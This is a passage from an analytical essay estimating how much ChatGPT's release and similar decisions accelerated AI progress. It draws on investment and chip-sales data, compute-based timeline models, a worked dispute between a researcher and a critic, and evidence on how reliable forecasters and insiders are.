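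The turning point in the yearly totals therefore falls between 2023 and 2024, after the release of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Capital spending at Amazon's cloud business fits that date, falling gradually as a share of revenue from 2015 to 2023 and then rising sharply to more than 75%, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. An analyst at Synergy Research Group, quoted by CIO Dive, instead dates the boom to ChatGPT's launch. Data centres take time to plan and build, so the launch could have caused a rise that began a year later. But the longer the assumed delay, the more other events could also explain the rise.

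Quarterly data can't show whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 mattered more, because the releases were three and a half months apart, with only one quarterly figure between them. The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting date. On Vanguard's figures, spending grew by 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, but by only 38% a year from 2022 to 2025, because 2023 was unusually low. The old trend is based on three years, two of them at the height of the pandemic.

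There is better evidence that the later growth was unusual. According to Epoch AI, the five companies' cash spending on property and equipment grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while the cash their businesses generated grew by 23%. They were therefore spending a rising share of that cash. Estimating how many months of AI progress the extra money bought requires a separate calculation.

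### Chips and training runs

Chip sales give a more precise date. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's main AI chips, first as a simple count and then as computing power, measured in H100s. (The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip in 2023.)

| Quarter | Chips sold | Computing power (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 |
| Q3 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 |
| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 |
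| Q1 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 |

Sales of computing power were almost flat through 2022, then more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2023. The second quarter was the first full quarter after GPT-4's release and the second after ChatGPT's. Some buyers had probably decided earlier, since these figures count sales rather than orders. The cloud companies' total spending fell in 2023, which suggests that they moved money towards AI before they raised their budgets.

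Part of the surge can be explained without ChatGPT. Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, the computing power sold rose nearly sixfold, while the number of chips sold rose 2.7-fold. The rest of the increase came from the switch to the H100, which is about three times as powerful as the A100 it replaced. Nvidia had started selling the H100 before ChatGPT came out. Without the boom, companies would still have bought the new chip, though perhaps more slowly, and the computing power sold could have roughly doubled even if the number of chips had stayed the same.

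Growth in training compute did not speed up after GPT-4. GPT-4 used nearly seventy times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out about 34 months later, a growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4, or slightly slower growth of about 3.9-fold a year. Epoch AI had already found that growth for leading models of all kinds slowed to 4.2-fold a year beginning around 2018.

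One possible reason is that much of the new computing power went to companies other than the leading labs, or to running models for customers. The boom may also have mattered more than the steady trend suggests, because each new record costs far more than the last, and growth might have slowed sharply if investors had not been willing to pay.

### Measured capability

Capability did speed up, but later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, models' time horizons, a combined score on mathematics tests, and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results.

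On the first three measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models, beginning with o1-preview, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher (a level shift) and rose two to three times as fast (a rate shift). Some smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, perhaps because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools.

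OpenAI released o1-preview about 21 months after ChatGPT. The timing suggests a new training method rather than a product launch, though labs also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at the same time. ChatGPT may still have brought in the money that paid for this work. An interrupted time series can't rule that out, because it finds when a trend changed but doesn't trace the cause back through two years of decisions.

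This analysis also does not show whether AI capabilities began improving faster when ChatGPT launched. Epoch AI measured the later acceleration against a trend fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Its Capabilities Index data begin with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT, which is too short a period to establish the earlier trend.

### A world without the release

All the trend comparisons use the past as a substitute for a world without the release. Economists usually prefer to compare people or companies affected by an event with others that were less affected or not affected at all. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues did this in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) for Claude Code 2.0, a programming tool that Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. They measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price had tracked the use of AI agents before the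 release. Hiring trends at more and less exposed companies had not differed significantly before the release. Over the next six months, growth in job advertisements was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of extra exposure.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would have kept hiring at similar rates without the release. Even if that is true, Claude Code may not be the only cause of the result, because Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same day.

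AI timelines have no obvious comparison group like the less exposed companies. Every serious lab learned about ChatGPT within days. Chinese labs were further from its market, but they were following it too, and the United States had restricted their access to advanced chips less than two months before the launch.

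## How much time does extra money or compute save?

ChatGPT affected every group of labs, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare against. They can instead use a forecasting model to estimate what would have happened without it. Such a model uses yearly figures for compute, staff and software to estimate when a milestone will be reached. To estimate a decision's effect, a researcher runs the model once with the actual inputs and once without whatever the decision added, then calculates the difference between the two dates.

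The model only converts inputs into dates. The researcher still has to estimate how much money or compute the decision added, and for how long. That estimate is often a guess, and refining the model's equations won't improve it.

### A lasting rise in compute

The simplest model needs only pen and paper. Suppose compute grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it equals C₀ × e^(gt), and the milestone arrives when compute reaches some level M. That takes ln(M/C₀)/g years. If a decision raises compute by a fraction x from today onwards, the starting point becomes C₀ × (1 + x) and the wait becomes (ln(M/C₀) − ln(1 + x))/g. Subtracting one from the other gives

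time saved = ln(1 + x) / g

M has dropped out, so nobody needs to know how much compute advanced AI requires.

According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so g is ln 3.3, or about 1.19.

| Lasting rise in compute | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6 days |
| 5% | 15 days |
| 20% | 8 weeks |
| 100% | 7 months |

These savings are small because compute is growing so fast. The world adds another 2% every six days anyway.

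The time saved also shrinks unless the extra compute grows as fast as the rest. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the chips in use at the end of a year arrived during that year. If buyers get 5% more chips for just one year, the stock is 3.5% larger at the end of it, which saves about ten days. A year later, those extra chips are 1% of a much larger stock and save three days, and the year after that they save one day. If half of a lasting 5% rise in spending goes to higher chip prices instead of more chips, the saving falls from 15 days to about a week.

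Software progress makes the rule less certain. If software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year regardless of how many chips labs have, effective compute grows more than elevenfold a year, and having 5% more chips saves only a week. But labs also use chips to test new algorithms. If 5% more chips eventually leads to proportionally better software too, the time saved goes back up to 15 days.

### A change in the growth rate

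A rate shift can matter far more than a level shift. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's compute is ln 1000 / ln 3.3 = 5.8 years away if compute grows 3.3-fold a year and 6.3 years away if it grows 3.0-fold, a difference of six months. To save six months with a level shift, a decision would have to raise compute about 80% above trend and keep it there.

When the growth rate changes, the delay also depends on how far away the milestone is. The same slowdown delays a milestone by two months if it needs ten times today's compute, and by a year if it needs a million times. So anyone estimating the effect of a rate shift has to say how far away the milestone is, and forecasters disagree about that.

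Few decisions change the growth rate permanently. If compute grows 3.3-fold instead of 3.0-fold for one year and growth then returns to its old rate, the world ends up with 10% more compute than otherwise, which puts it about a month ahead. Much of the argument over a release like ChatGPT is therefore about how many years of faster growth to attribute to it.

### From compute to longer tasks

The pen-and-paper rule says when the chips will be there, but not what AI will be able to do with them. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker connect the two in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using two equations:

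Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress, which rises with E, the compute labs use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and the larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

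After enough time, the second equation makes algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a steady share of a lab's research compute, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Between 2019 and 2025 both the time horizon and research compute grew at steady rates, which in this model can happen only if γ is constant. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute. (The lower figure of 45% for the effect of halving compute growth comes from adding human researchers to the model.) The steady trends don't prove this by themselves, since two things can grow steadily side by side without one driving the other. The causal claim comes from the equations.

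Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for a separate test. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after a correction for Meta having trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. The slope was about 0.45, so with the same algorithms, ten times the compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold.

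The test covers only two families, most of its time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the line flattens a little at the top. The implied rate of algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Each projected delay is the difference between the arrival dates in two runs. In one, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In the other, it follows the company's spending forecasts, as reported in 2025, and its growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2029 in the first run and 2033 in the second. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed falls in the period of slower growth. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability increases from two years to seven.

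This model deliberately excludes a software-only singularity, a runaway process in which AI systems do enough of the research that better AI could speed up the search for still better AI without any extra chips. The second equation includes only experimental compute, so adding researchers, human or artificial, would change nothing. Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

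The second equation also implies that a paper or product demonstration has little lasting effect if it improves algorithms without increasing compute. Suppose a lab finds a better algorithm early and everyone adopts it, but nobody buys more chips. With the easy idea used up, the next ones are harder to find, so the gain shrinks until algorithms return to the path determined by compute. Half of the gain is gone within months. Pass-through to a milestone five years away would be close to zero, whereas a lasting rise in compute would keep its full value.

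### Adding automated research

Thomas Kwa, who led the original study of time horizons, built a small model with the missing feedback in it and published it in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It also has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when AI can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, v sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps f between 0 and 1. Better software raises f, which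 frees people to work on the remaining tasks and improve the software further.

Kwa sets the model's eight parameters from these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v (higher means slower automation) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research inputs, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
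| Returns to labour and compute together, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β (higher means ideas get harder faster) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. That date depends most on the parameters β and v. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the whole project, but the model is small enough that anyone can work out what it implies for a counterfactual.

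When compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a lasting 5% increase puts compute 19 days ahead of schedule. The increase doesn't change human labour or existing software, so any milestone before 2029 arrives at most 19 days early, however strong the feedback from automation. Automation widens the capability gap between the runs with and without the extra compute, but progress is also faster by then, so the gap takes no longer to close. The same 5% saves more time when compute grows more slowly. At 1.25-fold annual growth, which the model reaches in 2058, it would save 80 days.

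The gain from finding an algorithm early still fades. In the first equation, a small one-off gain in S shrinks over time whenever α × v × f is less than β. This holds across Kwa's ranges, where α × v × f never exceeds 0.23 and β is never below 0.3. With values in the middle of the ranges and software improving at its January 2026 pace, half the gain is gone after about eight months. Like Whitfill and colleagues' model, this one takes compute as given, so it leaves out investors who see a demonstration and pay for a data centre. If GPT-3's success had a lasting effect on AI timelines, then under both models that effect came mainly through the spending that followed.

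### Which errors cancel?

Dates from these models are very uncertain, but the difference between two runs can be much less uncertain. Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's compute and the modeller has assumed 1,000. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, runs with and without a lasting 5% rise in compute both put the milestone about two years too early. The rise still saves 15 days, because the error is the same in both runs and cancels out. In random simulations, each pair of runs has to use the same random settings. Otherwise, the two dates may differ by years for reasons unrelated to the decision.

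When a decision changes the growth rate, an error in the estimated requirement cancels only partly. Slowing growth from 3.3-fold to 3.0-fold delays the date by eight months at the higher requirement and six months at the lower one.

The most troublesome errors concern how progress affects later progress. One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If progress is proportional to compute growth, the drop from 3.3-fold to 3.0-fold slows it by 8%. That delays a milestone two years away by two months, and one 23 years away by two years. Two people who agree on how a decision changed the supply of chips can therefore give estimates of the delay that differ twelvefold.

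The AI Futures Project has revised its model repeatedly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave the time horizon less weight, partly because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to fully automating coding. It gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

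A simple version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. One forecaster, Daniel, put uplift at 2 and the level needed for Automated Coder at 20, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. It must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it takes 15 months.

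The August version also simulates the leading company's training runs one by one, so a user can remove some compute and see how much later each milestone comes. This makes it better suited to counterfactuals than its predecessors, at least for policies that restrict chips.

Three months later, new evidence contradicted the part of the model that matters most here. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's research progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

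They kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary. They also investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check the underlying estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

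Kwa doubted that his model could be tested on past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The feedback is therefore the least tested part of these models, and it is also where the largest one has just failed. That failure could bias a counterfactual in either direction. If automated researchers need chips to run on, taking away compute also takes away researchers, and the delay could be more than proportional. But faster progress leaves less time for the effect of a change in rate to accumulate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. An 8% slowdown would delay that by about a month.

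### A worked dispute about ChatGPT

In early 2023, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, the technique used in ChatGPT, argued online with a critic of that work. The critic thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The researcher thought this was far too high until learning that the critic was counting total AI investment in 2023 as $200 billion to $500 billion. On that definition, $10 billion would add 2% to 5%, which the researcher was probably happy to accept.

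They still disagreed about the time saved. The researcher thought that a 2% to 5% rise in total investment would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, the researcher guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

The level-shift rule reproduces the researcher's first figure almost exactly. It can also show what the critic would need to assume:

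| Assumption about the $10 billion | Effective rise | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise, total of $200–500 billion | 2% to 5% | 6 to 15 days |
| Same rise for one year, milestone a year after that | 0.4% to 1% | 1 to 3 days |
| Lasting rise, each dollar worth 3 to 5 average ones | 6% to 25% | 2.5 to 10 weeks |
| Lasting rise, total of $50 billion | 20% | 8 weeks |

The third row gives the critic's main reason for a higher number. Much AI investment pays for applications that do little to advance general AI, and the critic expected the money that followed ChatGPT to go more directly toward general AI. The critic admitted that the multiplier of three to five was a guess, but a multiplier above one seems right for money that went into a race between leading labs.

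The last row comes from another participant, who doubted that the big technology companies could spend so much on AI so quickly. To spend $50 billion in a year, a single company would have had to pay for about 55,000 new staff and their equipment. This participant guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. The critic's total looks too high, given that the largest cloud companies' capital spending for all purposes was about $154 billion that year. Correcting it would strengthen the critic's conclusion only if the $10 billion stayed the same, since it would then be a larger share of a smaller total. But a smaller industry might also have reacted with less money.

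Even with the multiplier, the middle of the rule's range is around five or six weeks, about half of what the critic expected. The critic also gave some weight to an unlikely case in which ChatGPT greatly changed the race between companies. A 12% chance that this brought general AI forward by a year would add the missing six weeks. The disagreement had therefore moved from investment in 2023 to whether a product launch can cause a rate shift, which the level-shift rule does not cover.

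The researcher's strongest objection was that even without ChatGPT, people would soon have realized they were underestimating language models, probably when GPT-4 came out three and a half months later. It would then be better to ask how many dollars ChatGPT moved forward and by how long. Suppose that compute grew 3.3-fold a year once the boom began and would have grown 2.5-fold without it, and that GPT-4 would have started the same boom. ChatGPT then added three and a half months of the faster growth, which leaves the world with about 8% more compute and brings later milestones forward by three and a half weeks.

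That is near the top of the researcher's range. The slower growth rate is invented. If GPT-4 had been sold only to developers, with no popular chatbot to put it in, the boom might have taken a year to start instead. The same arithmetic would then give a saving of 12 weeks, in the middle of the critic's range.

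## How reliable are experts and insiders on these questions?

The researcher and the critic who argued about ChatGPT both had to guess what investors and rival labs would have done without it. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside forecasters a similar question. No other lab is known to have sought a forecast of how much a release would accelerate AI development.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

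OpenAI worried that a release could start a race, lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring advanced AI forward, which it called acceleration risk. It recruited forecasters based on their scores in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to GPT-4's timing, publicity and commercial form would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months to release GPT-4 and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

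OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It had finished training the model in August 2022 and had already spent six months on safety work. It also doubted that low-key publicity would achieve much, having learned from recent releases that this does little when people can easily try a new ability for themselves.

OpenAI published only a short account of the exercise, without probabilities, the number of forecasters or the indicators they considered, so "less acceleration" could mean a day or a year. OpenAI also didn't say when the forecasters answered. If they answered before ChatGPT's launch, they would have had to imagine how the public would react to a capable chatbot, but two months later they would have been judging how much GPT-4 could add to a race that had already begun. OpenAI described its approach as experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

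The direction of the forecast is unsurprising. If a model comes out six months later, rivals have six months less to respond by any fixed date, so an indicator such as the number of competing models at the end of 2023 would fall almost automatically. The date of a later milestone might not change at all. Still, the direction is easier to believe because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing a forecast that its own plan was the faster one.

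In a separate study of GPT-4's international effects, OpenAI concluded that the model would mostly increase demand for competing products in other countries. If so, some of the acceleration would come from companies that OpenAI's restraint after the launch could not affect.

### Which forecasts can anyone score?

Forecasting an event is the easiest of these skills to test. A common measure is the Brier score:

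score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an 80% chance that GPT-4 would be released by April 2023 scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and the average over many questions shows who forecasts well.

Forecasts of what would happen under each of several choices are harder to test. OpenAI's forecasters had to compare a launch on schedule with a launch six months later, and only the scheduled launch took place. Researchers could score the forecasts for that launch if OpenAI released them. They can't score the forecast effect of the delay, because they have no outcome for the later launch to compare with the actual one.

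Nobody can score judgements about what would have happened without a past decision, so a good record at ordinary forecasting is only indirect evidence that someone can estimate acceleration. The two skills probably overlap, since a person who understands how labs react to each other should do better at both.

### The recent record

Most people who forecast AI progress have recently underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting competitions) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts of benchmark scores were above average but still far too low.

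| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
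| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd attributes many of these misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

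Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 went out of date within weeks. In mid-January, the best model METR had measured could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The new measurement was very noisy, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained.

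Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

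People can also predict the pace of AI well but misjudge the competition between labs. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The scenario put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind it in late 2025. The AI Futures Project conceded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the lead among the top American companies was more like zero to two months. Estimates of how replaceable a lab is depend heavily on the size of that lead.

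Forecasts that are too slow can make a decision look more powerful than it was. Suppose someone in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, expected a milestone in 2030 and it arrived in 2027. If the same person was also two years too slow about milestones that ChatGPT could hardly have affected, only about one of the three years can be attributed to ChatGPT.

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

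Another comparison is more disputed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters have probably caught up with skilled humans on a test called ForecastBench, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test's human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024. Both have a stake in the answer, since De Neufville has worked with an AI forecasting company and Good Judgment sells human forecasts. The Metaculus comparison avoids the objection because the professionals and the bots competed in the same season. But it tested them on events that either happened or didn't, so it is weak evidence of how well they judge what-ifs.

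### Why experts disagree about what might have been

In the 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how specialists in world politics judge historical what-ifs. He asked experts on the Soviet Union whether the country would have avoided Stalinism if the Communist Party had removed Stalin in the 1920s, and whether the Cold War would have ended as it did without Ronald Reagan. The experts' politics predicted many of their answers. Conservatives tended to think the Soviet system would have produced another tyrant without Stalin, and that Reagan had been essential. Liberals were more inclined to think the opposite on both points.

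Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow later separated each what-if into several questions. For example, the archduke's driver could easily have taken a different turn in Sarajevo, avoiding the assassination that set off the First World War. It is less clear that Europe would then have avoided war in 1914, or that any peace would have lasted. Experts who believed the balance of power had made a great war likely could hardly deny that the driver might have gone another way, and they objected mainly that war would have come anyway. Experts who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions resisted such what-ifs the most.

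OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT off the web, but people disagree about what would have happened if it had. Someone who thinks cheaper chips drive progress will estimate that almost any single decision had little effect on timelines, while someone who thinks a few bold founders drive it will estimate a large effect. Both may have settled on an answer before considering the evidence about ChatGPT.

The same experts were much more willing to accept what-ifs when their own forecasts had failed. Some who had expected the Soviet Union to survive argued that they had almost been right, because the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Tetlock found that experts who liked firm conclusions also used this defence most often.

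But open-minded experts tended to overestimate outcomes that were described in detail. Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists how likely a violent outcome had been at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some first considered specific kinds of violence, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, with or without nuclear weapons. They gave violence a higher total probability, even though the detailed list covered the same possibilities as the single word. Flexible thinkers, who usually forecast better, were especially prone to this, and their probabilities could add up to more than 100%. If a critic describes five separate ways ChatGPT could have sped up AI, such a person may add too much for each one.

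### What insiders know, and what they want

When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's staff knew the company had finished training GPT-4 three months earlier. Outsiders who didn't know this would have expected a longer wait for the next impressive model, and so would have overestimated ChatGPT's effect. Insiders may also know whether a company chose a launch date because the product was ready, because it feared a rival or because it needed money.

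Insiders know much less about other companies than about their own. Luan, for example, worried that Google would beat OpenAI to a model like GPT-3, while Google's researchers were struggling to get enough chips for one. Insiders can also misjudge the public. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, with a highest guess of 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. An employee estimating its effect in November 2022 would probably have put it close to zero.

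An insider's incentives depend on the audience. A founder raising money wants to seem hard to replace, because investors have little reason to back a lab whose work others would do anyway. The same founder does better to seem replaceable when speaking to a regulator or a critic. Employees who joined a lab to make AI safer may want to believe that they made its work more careful without speeding it up.

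Sam Altman told Elon Musk in a May 2015 email, later made public through a lawsuit, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and suggested that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman wrote this before OpenAI existed, so hindsight can't have distorted it. But he was proposing a new AI project to a potential backer, and the idea that AI was coming anyway made the project easier to justify.

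People may also judge their own influence less well than other people's. In the March 2026 exchange about safety-minded researchers, one participant recalled a colleague's 2021 prediction that such researchers would speed AI up considerably, and thought it had proved largely right. Another replied that this colleague was now underestimating how much her own organisation, METR, was speeding AI up.

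### Asking better questions

Many estimates of acceleration rely on memory, as Cottier's interviews about GPT-3 partly did, and people who know how events turned out tend to believe they predicted them. Written forecasts from before a release avoid this problem. A lab that wants to keep its plans private could give its forecasts to an outside body to open after a year or two. If OpenAI kept its forecasters' answers about GPT-4, it could still publish them.

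The questions should be about things people can check later. For a new model, forecasters could estimate when the strongest rival will match it, how many AI chips companies will buy in the following year, and how many new labs will raise more than $1 billion. A forecasting model could then convert the extra chips into a timeline shift in weeks or months. To limit the inflation that Tetlock and Lebow found, the organisers can require each set of probabilities to add up to 100% and ask a separate group the undivided question.

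Each forecaster should give an estimate for every option the lab is considering. Suppose one forecaster expects a rival to match a model in December if it comes out in March, and the following February if it comes out in September. Another expects the rival to match it six months later in each case, in June or August. They disagree about when the rival will catch up, but both expect the six-month delay in release to hold it back by two months.

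The question must also state the reason for a delay. If forecasters hear only that a company has postponed its model by six months, they may infer that it found a serious fault and that its rivals will run into the same one. They will then predict slower progress because of the fault, not the delay. The organisers could specify a cause that has nothing to do with the model, such as a dispute over an office lease. Better still, a company with two acceptable launch dates could choose between them at random. If labs did this for several dozen small releases, researchers could measure how rivals responded instead of relying on forecasts, though the results might not apply to a landmark release like ChatGPT.

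Averaging many independent forecasts usually reduces error, but it would have helped less with the forecasts Todd reviewed, because most of them erred in the same direction. Adding weak forecasters can also make a group less accurate. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the best ten.

AI forecasters might help reduce hindsight bias too. Developers could train one only on text from before November 2022, then ask it what a well-informed person should have expected from ChatGPT. They would need to make sure the training data included no later text, and the model would still lack information about the labs' private plans.

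Documents that become available later can test claims about those plans. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that historians write down what they expect unreleased records to show, with their reasons and confidence levels, and check when the records appear. It calls such predictions retrodictions. It also suggests tournaments in which the organisers already have the documents and the contestants don't. For AI, contestants could guess whether Google's plans in October 2022 included a launch date for a public chatbot. Those who guessed best would deserve some trust on what Google would have done without ChatGPT.

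Trust in insiders' knowledge of company plans should be limited, because companies miss deadlines and change their minds. A plan to launch in May doesn't prove that Google would have launched in May. But if Google had no plan to launch within a year, it would be hard to argue that a Google chatbot was only weeks away.

Even good documents may not change many minds. Tetlock asked specialists to imagine that researchers had found evidence in the Kremlin's archives about a disputed point of Soviet history. The specialists found more fault with the research when its conclusions contradicted their views. Gill and colleagues recommend that scholars who disagree agree in advance on which retrodictions matter and how to test them. The two sides of the ChatGPT dispute could do this now by deciding together which findings about Google's launch plans would lead each side to revise its estimate.

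## Why do estimates for the same decision differ so widely?

The researcher and the critic could agree about Google's launch plans and still give very different figures for ChatGPT. Most estimates of acceleration multiply several uncertain numbers, so modest disagreements about each number can compound into a very large disagreement about the result.

### A chain of uncertain factors

Consider an imaginary product release, with invented ranges for three numbers:

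- The release permanently raises AI investment by 2% to 10%, not counting money that would have come anyway.
- Each extra dollar does one to five times as much for advanced AI as the average dollar of AI investment.
- Pass-through to the milestone is between 0.25 and 1.

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and extra money buys a proportional amount of it, then

time saved = pass-through × ln(1 + extra investment × relevance) / ln 3.3

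The lowest values give a day and a half, and the highest give about four months, roughly eighty times as long. Estimates can differ widely even when nobody holds an extreme view. If one person chooses 3%, 1 and 0.5, and another chooses 8%, 4 and 1, no pair of numbers differs by more than a factor of four, but the first person's estimate is less than five days and the second's is twelve weeks.

With all three factors at middle values (4.5% extra investment, a relevance of 2.2 and a pass-through of 0.5), the release saves about two weeks. To see how much each factor contributes, we can vary one at a time and hold the other two at these values.

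| Factor varied | Range | Time saved | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2% to 10% | 7 to 31 days | 4.6 |
| Relevance of the money | 1 to 5 | 7 to 31 days | 4.6 |
| Pass-through | 0.25 to 1 | 7 to 29 days | 4.0 |

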